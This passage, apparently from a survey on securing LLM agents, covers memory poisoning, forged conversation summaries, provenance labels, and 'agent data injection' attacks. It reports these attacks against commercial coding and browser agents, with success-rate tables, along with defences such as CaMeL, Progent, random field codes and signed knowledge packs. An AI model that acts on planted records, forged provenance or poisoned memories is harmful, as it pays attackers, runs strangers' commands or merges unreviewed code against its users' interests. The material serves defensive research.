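These memories mostly went unused until a related task came up. In the tests of actions, a model that selected relevant memories retrieved the planted one in 94 to 98 per cent of related tasks but only 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. When the planted memory was in an agent's context during a related task, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of cases. A company that tests its agent on a few routine requests could therefore easily miss a poisoned memory.

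Detectors and warnings have the same weaknesses here as against ordinary prompt injection. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84.4 per cent of attacks that contained explicit commands or other conspicuous patterns, but only 42.5 per cent of those that resembled normal content. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an optimised set of instructions in the system prompt cut the rate at which the model Kimi-K2.6 stored false preferences from 95 to 6.2 per cent. An attack adapted to those instructions raised the rate to 64.6 per cent.

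### How a summary loses its sources

A note such as "The supplier's account ends in 4471" could have come from the contract, the clerk or a stranger. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often agents lose track of where a claim came from. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories in which the same claim came from the user in one history and from a source with no authority over the matter in the other. They then had seven models write memories using seven methods.

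In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system stored some unauthorised claims as memories that implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided this only by storing none of those claims. On average, the systems gave 17.8 per cent of the unauthorised claims too much authority, stored 8.2 per cent with their limits intact and dropped 74.0 per cent, which accounts for much of the apparent safety.

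Zhan and colleagues next gave models a stored claim with its source removed and a task that required it. The models could not tell whether the original source permitted the action, and took it in 50.3 per cent of cases where the source did not and 49.4 per cent where it did. Mentioning the source in the note's text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5 per cent. Attaching a correct authority label as separate metadata lowered it to 5.8 per cent, while permitted actions rose slightly. The label works only if the model respects it, and GPT-5.4 mini ignored it often enough to take 33.1 per cent of the forbidden actions.

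The safe rule is that a summary inherits the lowest integrity label among its sources. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the pieces of text that went into it, then

integrity(summary) = min(integrity(*x*₁), …, integrity(*x*ₙ))

This rule can make memory useless when it is applied to a whole conversation. Zhan and colleagues gave each memory the least trusted label in the conversation that produced it. In the full test, from conversation to action, this stopped all actions, both forbidden and permitted.

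Labelling each memory separately worked much better. A model identified the message that mainly supported the memory, and a fixed rule turned that message's role into a label. Forbidden actions fell from 16.9 to 0.0 per cent, and success on permitted tasks barely changed, going from 39.7 to 40.0 per cent. The weak point is the model that identifies the source, which gave 0.6 per cent of memories too much authority. An attacker who wrote text to mislead it could probably raise that share.

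### When a summary takes the user's place

Compaction can do similar damage within a single session. In a study by Fei and colleagues, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex inserted the model's summary of the conversation as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded. The harness thus presents the summary, including any outside text it quotes, as the user's own words.

This undermines defences that derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. Progent, for example, has a model read the request and list the tool calls and arguments the agent may use. In one experiment, the user gave a landlord's account number, then asked about a notice in which an attacker had placed a different number. After compaction had replaced the conversation with a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in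 290 of 320 cases, while those derived from the user's own messages never did. When the stronger GPT-5.5 wrote the permissions, those derived from the summary still allowed the payment in 59 per cent of cases.

The models that wrote the summaries were good at noticing commands. In one set of tests, they flagged the attacker's account in 219 of the 220 summaries that had kept it from a planted instruction. When the attacker stated the account as ordinary data, they mostly left it unflagged. Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let *p*_L be the probability that a system which sees only text accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. Then

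*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how distinguishable the two situations are from the text alone, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 90 per cent of genuine account numbers, it must accept at least 80 per cent of forged ones.

Their remedy gives the agent and the permission system different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the permission system receives only the user's original messages, which the harness authenticates on arrival and copies word for word. In 40 attacked test sessions, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. OpenAI made a simpler change in October 2026, when it had Codex's reviewing component attribute summaries to the assistant. A filter that Fei and colleagues built on this principle worked within one process but accepted old or spliced messages that returned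 through files the agent could edit.

Progent normally fixes its permissions at the first request, which would keep the summary out. Fei and colleagues had it derive new permissions for each request because, in their tests, agents completed 41 of 60 second tasks that way and only 7 of 60 with fixed permissions. Their remedy also protects only what the user has stated. If a clerk asks the agent to "pay the invoice", the agent has to get the account number from a document, and the clerk's request, though authentic, can't establish whether that document is genuine.

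### Carrying labels into the next request

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses the case where an invoice arrives on Monday and leads to a payment on Tuesday. In SPA, a model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The system stores each result with its confidentiality and integrity labels and a description of what it represents. When a clerk asks on Tuesday to pay Monday's invoice, the planning model receives only the description. Its plan can retrieve the account number, but the number keeps its original untrusted label. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan before running it.

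Asking a model to summarise the invoice doesn't get around this, because the summary inherits the invoice's label. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on 97 office tasks, both as single requests and split into several.

| Tasks | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
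| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The drawback of the label checks is much clearer than their benefit. Attacks almost never succeeded even without the checks, probably because the model planned before it read any new tool results. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack only weakly tests delayed memory poisoning. The checks reduced the number of tasks SPA completed by nearly half, mainly because ordinary office work often uses outside data in an action. Storage itself worked well. With the checks on, later plans retrieved the earlier result in 89.9 per cent of the cases where one existed.

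### Old memories and their labels

If trust labels can only fall, an agent's memory becomes less usable over time. Suppose that 10 per cent of an agent's stored items are untrusted and that each summary draws on a random selection. A summary of 10 items has a 35 per cent chance of containing nothing untrusted, but a summary of 30 has only a 4 per cent chance. Summaries of summaries are even less likely to be free of untrusted content. After a year, the purchasing agent might be unable to use most of its notes when making a payment, including notes that originally came from the clerk.

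Relaxing the labels brings back the original danger. If notes became trusted after 30 days, for example, an attacker could plant one and wait. It is better to delete old notes than to trust them. Expiry limits how long a planted memory can lie dormant, but a new summary must keep the earliest expiry date among its sources, or each rewrite will extend the life of the planted text. Expiry also has to cover skills and scheduled jobs created from a note, since these can keep working after the note is deleted.

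Keeping trusted and untrusted text in separate stores reduces the problem at its source. The company could keep the clerk's own instructions in a store that the agent can't edit and put notes on incoming mail in another. The harness would load the instructions automatically. It would let the agent search the notes for background but never take a payee from them. Dash and colleagues recommend isolating sources this way, though they did not test it.

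*LMLineage* (2026) tracks origins more finely, estimating them for each sentence and keeping the estimates through compaction. In one real session, it attributed 66 per cent of a sentence to a tool result and the rest to the model. These estimates help with investigating an incident or removing memories by source, but a percentage is a poor basis for authorising a payment, because the only part of the sentence that matters may be a short account number.

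### Deleting what came from a bad document

Deleting a forged invoice doesn't remove what the agent has already made from it, such as a note, a monthly summary that used the note and a payment skill built from the summary.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats memory as a graph that links each item to everything the agent produced from it. When a source turns out to be bad, the system follows these links to withdraw every affected item, then tries to rebuild the useful ones from sources that remain valid. After a deletion, correction or change of software, six existing memory systems left 69.8 to 94.3 per cent of the affected items available. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as the graph is complete. Zhao and colleagues assumed that it was and did not test deliberate attacks.

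MemoRepair was less successful at rebuilding. After deletions, it restored 22.4 per cent of the items it considered repairable in one benchmark and 5.1 per cent in the other. It often failed because an item couldn't be recreated without the deleted source. A case in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) shows why rebuilding matters. An agent had stored a false label for a button as an observation, a derived fact and a short answer. Deleting all three memories did not restore the right answer. The agent recovered it only when the system replayed the earlier steps with correct information.

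When a fact changes, some of what was derived from it may still be correct. In the tests reported in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), selective repair needed 44 to 57 per cent fewer re-derivations with almost no loss of accuracy. Selective repair makes sense when a supplier corrects its phone number. After a forgery, the company has good reason to withdraw everything derived from it first and decide afterwards what was harmless.

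Tracing where memories came from works better than searching them for suspicious content. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agent memory, includes operations for forgetting and expiring entries. Its developers tested recovery on their own benchmark, which contains 30 poisoned memories and gives a score of zero for either doing nothing or wiping the whole store. Content detectors scored 0.036, and the most effective method used each entry's provenance.

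Provenance can't be added after the fact. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, systems that lose detail when they summarise destroy the lineage that a later deletion would need to follow. If the purchasing agent never recorded what went into its monthly summary, the company can delete the forged invoice but can't tell which of the agent's remaining notes came from it.

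## Knowing where a piece of text came from

A text's provenance is the record of where it came from and what has been done to it. The first entry, the text's origin, is often the hardest to get right. Suppose a colleague in the legal department sends the clerk two lines of comment above a forwarded message from a supplier. The mail server can show that the email came from the colleague's account, but not who wrote the forwarded part. Even knowing both would not settle whether the purchasing agent may take an account number from the forwarded part.

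### Channel, author and trust

The channel is the route by which a text reached the agent, such as the accounts inbox or a wiki search. The harness can always record the channel because it ran the tool call. The author is whoever wrote a particular part of the text. Identifying the author takes evidence, such as a login record, and one document can have several authors. Trust is the company's decision about what the agent may use the text for, and nothing in the text determines it.

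| Text | Channel | Possible authors | Trust the company might assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment procedure | Company wiki | Any employee | Follow the steps, but never take a payee from the page |
| Colleague's email with a forwarded message | Accounts inbox | The colleague and unknown outsiders | Use as background |
| Comment on a public software project | Code-hosting site | Anyone with an account | Summarize only |
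| Paragraph the clerk pastes into the chat | Clerk's own session | Anyone | Depends on where the clerk found it |

A colleague's email can contain a copied paragraph, so it isn't always clear whether an input is trusted. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist planted commands, takes the common view that it usually is clear. It counts an email from someone the user knows as trusted and a copied paragraph as untrusted, but the colleague's email fits both descriptions.

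Knowing who wrote a piece of text doesn't settle whether to trust it. Chang and colleagues point out that a request for details of a planned share offering may be legitimate if it comes from a colleague and an attack if it comes from an outsider. But a dishonest colleague can also plant a command, so a trusted label doesn't guarantee harmless content. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, a label records where a value entered the system, not whether it is correct. If the robot's camera reads a destination off a sign, the destination keeps the label "camera" however clear the sign is. A separate policy lists which labels may set each field, and only an operator or supervisor may set the final destination. A purchasing agent could similarly take the amount claimed from an invoice but accept the payee only from the contract.

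### Documents with several authors

A label that offers only "trusted" or "untrusted" fits the wiki badly, because employees wrote it but any one of them could have tampered with it. Costa and colleagues describe a richer integrity label, the set of people who could have written a text. When the agent combines two texts, the result gets the union of their sets:

writers(*x* + *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

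If six lawyers can edit the contract and all 400 employees can edit the wiki, a summary of both has 400 possible writers. The company can require that every possible writer of a payee's account number belong to the legal department, and a number taken from the summary would fail that test. The company could use the wiki's edit history to narrow the list of possible writers for each paragraph, but it would then be relying on login records, which identify an attacker with a stolen password as the employee.

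In emails, it is hard to tell where one author's text ends and another's begins. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the controls on nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where the harness marks quoted and forwarded messages as untrusted regardless of who sent them. When a colleague forwards a message, software can often recognize the forwarded part by its header lines, but nothing marks a sentence that the colleague copied from a supplier's website into the comment above it. The safe choice is to label the whole body as if its least trusted possible author had written it, but then the agent can't rely on the colleague's own words either.

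Public software projects mix text from different authors even more, but they keep better records of who wrote it. GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, lets strangers comment on public projects. In December 2025, it introduced a lockdown mode for the software that connects agents to the site (GitHub, 2025). In public projects, this mode gives agents only content whose author has permission to change the code. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a finer scheme with five levels.

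| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its main code, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private projects |
| Unapproved | Content from outside contributors |
| None | Content from users with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content from accounts that the maintainers have blocked |

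The project's maintainers choose a minimum trust level, and a gateway outside the model removes any text below that level before the model receives it. A stranger's code reaches the top level once an authorized person merges it, because trust at that level doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

The scheme is weaker for private projects. According to GitHub's documentation, everything in them counts as approved, and no filter applies by default. But an employee may well have pasted a customer's message into a private discussion. In public projects, the filter can also block text the agent needs. An agent that sorts bug reports or detects spam has to read what strangers write, and GitHub lists both as tasks for which maintainers can switch lockdown off.

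Labels can also be too coarse within a single record. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets a tool label its whole result, each field, or anything in between. *Causality Laundering* (2026) observes that labels for individual fields help only if the developer who installs the tool sets them. Otherwise every field inherits one label. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which introduces a version of FIDES for developers, gives an example in which a tool fetches a bug report, puts its title, text and author's name into one item, and labels the item untrusted. This is safe, but it labels the author's name untrusted even though the name came from GitHub's own records. A rule to act only on maintainers' reports would then have no trusted name to check.

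### Agent data injection

Separate labels for each field don't help if the model mistakes where a field ends. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates attacks that exploit this. An email tool typically returns a structured record with punctuation between the fields. The mail service fills in the sender, and the writer fills in the subject and body. An ordinary program reads the punctuation by fixed rules, so it treats everything in the body as body text. A language model only infers the structure, so if the body contains text that resembles another record, the model may treat one email as two, the second apparently from a trusted sender.

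Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *T* the trusted data that tools generate themselves, *U* the untrusted data that outsiders can write, and *A* the attacker's text. Choi and colleagues express the contrast with command injection as follows:

Command injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

Agent data injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The left-hand sides are the same because in both cases the attacker adds text to untrusted data. The model responds almost as if that text had been part of its instructions under command injection, and almost as if a tool had supplied it under agent data injection. For an example of the latter, suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the account named in the latest email from the head of legal. The agent instead pays the account named in a fake email that a stranger wrote inside the body of another email.

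Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on commercial products. Browser agents such as Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity refer to each button on a page by a number. A product review that imitated a page entry and included the purchase button's number could make an agent buy the product when its user had asked only for a summary of the reviews. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mistook a stranger's comment for a maintainer's and ran the command it recommended. In another demonstration, planted text that imitated the record of an earlier tool call led the coding agents to conclude that they had already inspected a proposed change, so they merged it without reading the real code.

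The coding agents asked their users for approval first. But the explanation they displayed was based on the same misreading, so a user would have read that the maintainer had recommended the command. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click a button without saying which one.

Choi and colleagues measured the weakness in models alone by asking six models simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, about structured records. The records were in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, or were simplified descriptions of web pages. The table gives the share of attacks in which the model returned the attacker's data.

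| Model | JSON | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

With JSON, imitations succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 35.8 to 43.3 per cent of cases even when their punctuation was wrong. A complete false record worked much better than isolated false fields, which succeeded in 11.8 to 20.0 per cent of cases across the models. All six models date from 2025, and newer models may be less vulnerable, especially if developers train them against this attack.

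### Why defences against commands miss it

Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 office tasks in a simulated environment and compared 108 data injections with 935 command injections. Data injections succeeded at a far higher rate than command injections, which succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases with no added defence and in at most 0.7 per cent under every defence.

| Defence | Approach | Success of data injection |
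|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Detects planted commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes | Mark genuine field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | A separate model reads untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
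| Progent | Restricts tool calls and their arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the command injections but none of the data injections, because they contained no commands. AlignmentCheck checks for actions that depart from the user's request, and the actions caused by the data injections didn't. It sent 14 of the 108 attacks to a human reviewer, but gave the right reason for only one of them. Advance planning also helps little, because the plan can be correct while a value that the agent fills in later is false.

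CaMeL's strict version stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5 to 36.5 per cent. The normal version did worse than its design should allow because a programming error dropped the labels when the separate model extracted values.

### What a model takes as evidence of origin

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for why models misjudge the origin of text. Developers train models to treat messages differently according to their role markers. Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical web text inside different role markers, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect. They then marked text written in the style of a user as a tool result. In four open models, the probes still gave a probability of 76 to 88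 per cent that it was user text. Inside these models, writing text in a user's style has nearly the same effect as giving it the user's marker.

Attacks were more likely to work when the model's internal activity resembled its response to user text. Ye and colleagues placed one command inside 212 different framings and ran 1,000 attempts. The success rate was 2 per cent where the resemblance was weakest and 70 per cent where it was strongest. Simply stating that the user had written the text often increased the resemblance. These results show only a correlation, but another of their experiments supports a causal link. When they rewrote forged model reasoning in a neutral style and kept its argument, attack success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. They probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest models may behave differently. They also studied roles rather than data fields, although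 the same weakness probably contributes to agent data injection.

Telling the model more about where text came from can even do harm. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested agents that delegate work to subagents whose identities are displayed. Even when a subagent contradicted a risky response, the coordinating agent acted on it in an average of 72 per cent of cases. Of the run-time defences tested, hiding the identities helped most consistently.

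An attacker can imitate any provenance that the model reads as text, so software outside the model has to hold the provenance record and check it. For example, when a purchasing agent asks to pay a supplier, the harness can ignore the account number the model provides and look up the supplier in a register that the legal department maintains. A forged record could then still make the agent choose the wrong supplier, but only one in the register.

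For values that can't be checked against a register, *Kairos* (2026) uses a monitor outside the agent to record every value that arrives from a trusted source. The agent can't add to this record. A forged email may lead the model to treat an account number as coming from the head of legal, but the number will still be missing from the record. *Flowsh* (2026) protects labels on files in a similar way. It gives an agent a command line that can create and edit files but can't change their labels. If a command writes a label, Flowsh discards it and stores the correct one.

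### Envelopes, random codes and their costs

Many systems still put provenance in the context, because the model needs some idea of who sent a message to do its work. In Maiti's system, the harness wraps each incoming message in a metadata envelope, which it fills in with the sender's identity, the channel, the time and the route. The model is told to trust only the envelope on these points. This is a response to an attack from an earlier study, in which somebody took control of an agent in a new channel by changing their display name, which senders choose themselves, to match that of the agent's owner.

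Maiti calls this the most brittle of the system's four layers of defence, because it depends on the model following instructions about how to read its input. Adding a cryptographic signature to the envelope wouldn't change that unless software checked the signature. The envelope is more useful if the harness also keeps its own copy and uses that copy to decide whether the sender may request a payment.

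Random codes make genuine fields harder to imitate. The harness adds a fresh six-character code to the name of every genuine field and tells the model to trust only fields that carry it. With 36 possible letters and digits for each character, there are about 2.2 billion possible codes. In Choi and colleagues' tests on JSON, this cut the attack success rate to between 0 and 3 per cent, and guessing the code correctly hardly helped the attacker. On web pages, where the code replaced each button's number, attacks never worked unless the attacker guessed the code, in which case they succeeded 60 to 100 per cent of the time. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, already used random identifiers, and the attack used on the other browser agents failed against it.

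With the codes added, four of the six models answered ordinary JSON questions about as well as before, but Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 81.2 to 74.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 83.9 to 78.6. The larger drawback is that the codes don't stop every attack. In the agent tests, 28.7 per cent of attacks still succeeded, typically by adding a false item to a list. For example, an agent that totals a month of transactions may include an invented one without checking whether its fields carry the code. The codes also can't mark free text, because it has no field names.

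Removing suspicious punctuation from outside text does more harm to accuracy. It reduced the attack success rate to at most 3 per cent on JSON and 26.7 per cent on web pages, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths that the models needed. The share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent on JSON, and from 98–100 per cent to 67–81 per cent on web pages.

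### Who assigns the first label

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that every labelling scheme depends on whatever assigns the first labels. Later steps only combine and compare labels, so they can't detect that a text was mislabelled on arrival. The assignment of first labels is therefore part of the trusted computing base, the components whose failure defeats the security of the whole system. Narisetty and colleagues found this assignment under-specified in every system they surveyed, and they expect deployments to fail over details such as which email header to believe, which span of a document a label covers and which other agent supplied a result.

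This argument is based on the systems' designs. The experiment tested Progent, which doesn't track provenance, so it can't show how often first labels are wrong in practice. But the two main examples are easy to verify.

Some systems, including that of Costa and colleagues by default, trust whatever the user types. Narisetty and colleagues credit Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) with identifying the flaw in this assumption, which is that someone can trick a user into pasting outside text. For example, a clerk might copy a paragraph containing a stranger's account number from a supplier's email into the chat and ask the agent to deal with it. The agent would then treat the number as the clerk's own words. A permission system that reads only the user's authenticated messages, such as the one Fei and colleagues built to resist forged summaries, would accept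 the number too. A chat window could detect pasting and mark the text as untrusted, but this would fail if the clerk retyped the number.

The other example is a missing label. When Microsoft released its version of FIDES in May 2026, it warned that "a tool you forget to label is treated as trusted/public". Microsoft's documentation describes a safer default, which treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted. However, it also states that an individual item without a label counts as trusted, and that a tool with no declared label passes on the combined label of its inputs. If an unlabelled web search tool ran on the clerk's own query, its results would be trusted under the last rule but untrusted under the safer default, so a developer would have to test which applies.

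Treating everything unlabelled as untrusted is the better choice for an agent that can make payments, because a forgotten label causes a blocked task that somebody will notice. But blocked tasks also give busy staff a reason to mark sources as trusted just to get work done. In the research designs reviewed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), developers or administrators most often assign the labels, at deployment. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) saves them effort by having a language model draft the labels for people to correct. Either way, labels go out of date. If the company later lets contractors edit its wiki, the label "employees only" becomes false even though nobody has changed it.

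The program that assigns labels can also be faulty. GitHub's lockdown mode had such a bug on servers that handled several users. According to Docker's *CVE 2026 48529*, the server stored the first user's identity and used it to check content for every later user, so it could pass on text it should have withheld. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) rates the flaw as medium (6.0 out of 10) and lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected.

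Even correct software can record only what it can learn from the channel, such as which account sent a message. GitHub Next concedes that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments still receive the "approved" label. New bank details sent from a supplier's hijacked mailbox would likewise get the supplier's label.

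## What a data owner's attestation proves

A supplier can protect its customers against a hijacked mailbox by signing each invoice with a cryptographic key kept outside the mailbox. Someone who took over the mailbox could still send messages, but not a validly signed invoice. The signature is an attestation, a statement by an identifiable party that something is true of a piece of data. The purchasing agent's harness can check it in milliseconds, before the model reads anything. It is less clear what a successful check proves to the company.

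An owner might want to attest to any of six things, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | For an invoice | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The supplier issued it | A signature, if the company knows the supplier's key |
| Unaltered | Nobody has changed the account number | A signature that covers the document's hash |
| Current | No later invoice replaces it | Expiry dates, version numbers, revocation |
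| Permitted use | The customer may process it with an agent | Signed terms, if the signer had the right to set them |
| Accurate | The goods arrived and the price is right | Evidence from outside the document |
| No hostile text | It contains no commands for an agent | Inspection, which can miss things |

An owner can also sign the sentence "this invoice is accurate". The signature proves that the key's holder signed that sentence, which is useful in a dispute, but it doesn't prove that the invoice is accurate. *Content Credentials* is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for attaching signed records to media and documents. It likewise lets others verify the stored information cryptographically, but leaves them to assess its trustworthiness under a defined trust model.

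### Hashes, signatures and dates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing one digit of an account number in a file gives a very different hash, and the function is designed to make it impractical to find two files with the same hash. But a hash alone shows only whether two copies match. If an attacker replaces both an invoice and the hash published beside it, the forged invoice will pass the check.

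A signature ties the hash to whoever holds a particular key. The supplier generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to customers. It uses the private key and the document's hash to compute the signature, and anyone with the public key can check the result:

verify(public key, hash(document), signature) = yes or no

An owner's signature verifies only if the document is unchanged and the signer had the private key. An owner with thousands of files can list their hashes in a manifest and sign just the manifest.

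Last year's price list still has a valid signature, so the company needs another way to know that the list is out of date. The owner can include an expiry date, after which the receiver should stop accepting the document. A sequence number, which rises with every release, lets the receiver reject anything no newer than what it already has. If someone steals a key, the owner can revoke it by announcing that nobody should accept it any longer, but this only works for receivers who look for the announcement.

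Revoking a stolen key can cast doubt on documents that the owner signed before the theft. If a thief took the supplier's key in June, the invoices signed in May are still genuine. C2PA therefore allows an issuer to revoke only some of a key's signatures, based on their time-stamps. It also allows a signed record to remain valid after its credentials expire. The time-stamp has to come from an independent service, because a thief with the key could otherwise backdate a forgery to May.

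Much of this technology is already in use. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) lists sigstore for software, C2PA for images and video, and SchemaPin for agents' tool descriptions, which a program can verify before using the tool.

### A validly signed pack with false contents

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested what these checks catch when an AI system receives its documents in signed bundles, which they call knowledge packs. The packs are meant for ships, remote industrial sites and other places with little or no internet access. The test pack held 950 passages from Wikipedia articles, an index, and a signed manifest of hashes. A Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer cut off from the network, searched the pack and gave the three best passages to a language model.

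A test on the device compared two ways of checking eleven packs. The simple check accepted a signature by any key on the device's list and then compared the hashes. The layered check also required that the key was the one named in the manifest and had not been revoked, and that the pack had a higher sequence number than the installed pack, had not expired, and suited the device's encoder.

| Pack | Signature and hashes | Layered checks |
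|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Built for a different encoder | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
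| One passage modified | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Validly signed, with false passages | Accepted | Accepted |

The simple check accepted six of the nine update attacks, and the layered check accepted none. Its median time was 4.55 milliseconds, against 4.53 for the simple check. The layered check was easy to get wrong, however. The first version tested the signature against every key on the list but looked up revocation only for the key that the manifest named, so a pack signed with the revoked key could pass if its manifest named the current one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during review, fixed it and repeated the tests.

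The corrected version still has gaps. The expiry check depends on the device's clock. Without a trusted clock, the device can reject an older pack but can't detect that someone is withholding a newer one. The tests also did not cover an attacker who could reset the stored sequence number or tamper with the list of keys.

The researchers poisoned the eleventh pack. They chose 30 questions that a 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly from the clean pack. For each question, they wrote five short passages that restated it and gave a wrong answer taken from another question of the same type. They added these 150 passages to the pack and signed it with the publisher's current key. Every cryptographic check correctly passed, because the right publisher had signed exactly these bytes.

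The model then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. The planted passages appeared in the results for every question and filled an average of 2.9 of the three places. Checking how well the passages matched the question didn't help, because the planted passages restated the question. Checking that the answer followed from the passages didn't help either, because the planted answer did follow from them. After all the checks, 13 of the 14 planted answers remained.

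These numbers shouldn't be generalized. The model was small, it had already answered the questions correctly, and the false passages followed a template that a human editor might well have noticed. The false passages also amounted to 15.8 per cent of the original collection, and the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough. As in PoisonedRAG, almost all the text the model read was planted. A stronger model with access to some true passages might have resisted more often, but the signature would still be valid and would play no part in that resistance.

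### From "validly signed" to "safe to rely on"

Someone who lets an agent rely on a document because its signature is valid is assuming a good deal more than the check establishes:

1. The key belongs to the data owner.
2. Nobody else can use the key.
3. The owner wrote or checked everything it signed.
4. The owner is honest and right.
5. The content suits the task.

All five have to be true. If each held independently in 95 per cent of cases, all five would hold in only 77 per cent.

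A signature identifies the data owner only if the key belongs to the owner. If the harness accepts whatever public key arrives with an invoice, a forger can enclose their own, so the company has to get the supplier's key some other way, for example from the signed contract. Even then, the key may identify something other than the person whose word matters. Since version 2.0, C2PA's trust model has covered the programs that generate claims and the parties that sign them, and naming a human author is optional. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar point about the credentials that companies issue to running programs. Such a credential "authenticates the container and not the content", so an invoice from the supplier's billing server is only as reliable as what somebody typed into the server.

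Relying on an attestation means assuming that nobody else can use the owner's key. Owners may not notice a theft for months, and until they do, they won't know to revoke the key. Even then, revocation can fail. In September 2025, after a security flaw came to light, Nikon was revoking the certificates its cameras used to sign photographs. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that this covered every certificate issued to date. But a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Online validation tools accepted the new pictures. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that the tools could have checked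 for revocation, but the standard procedure didn't include it.

**A data owner's attestation does not prove that the owner wrote or checked everything it covers.** A flaw in the Nikon Z6 III let the camera sign a picture it had not taken, without anyone stealing a key from Nikon. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the signing camera photographed only blackness with its lens cap on, and everything visible in the result came from a camera without the signing feature. The official verification tool accepted the result. A later demonstration got a valid signature onto a copy of an AI-generated image.

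Organizations have the same problem whenever they sign automatically. If a supplier's mail server signs all outgoing messages, it will also sign a stranger's message that an employee forwards. A website that signs its pages may also be signing its visitors' comments. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues note in *IPI-proxy* (2026) that limiting an agent to approved sites still leaves it exposed to hidden instructions in the pages those sites serve. Their tool lets a company test for this by inserting any of 820 known attack texts into real pages on their way to the agent. It measures how an agent would react to such text, but not how often approved sites carry it.

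A data owner's attestation doesn't prove that the owner is honest or that the data is right. A dishonest supplier can validly sign an invoice for goods it never delivered. More often, an honest one signs an invoice that contains a typing error. Some organizations require several people to sign, which makes fraud harder but doesn't help if they all rely on the same wrong delivery record.

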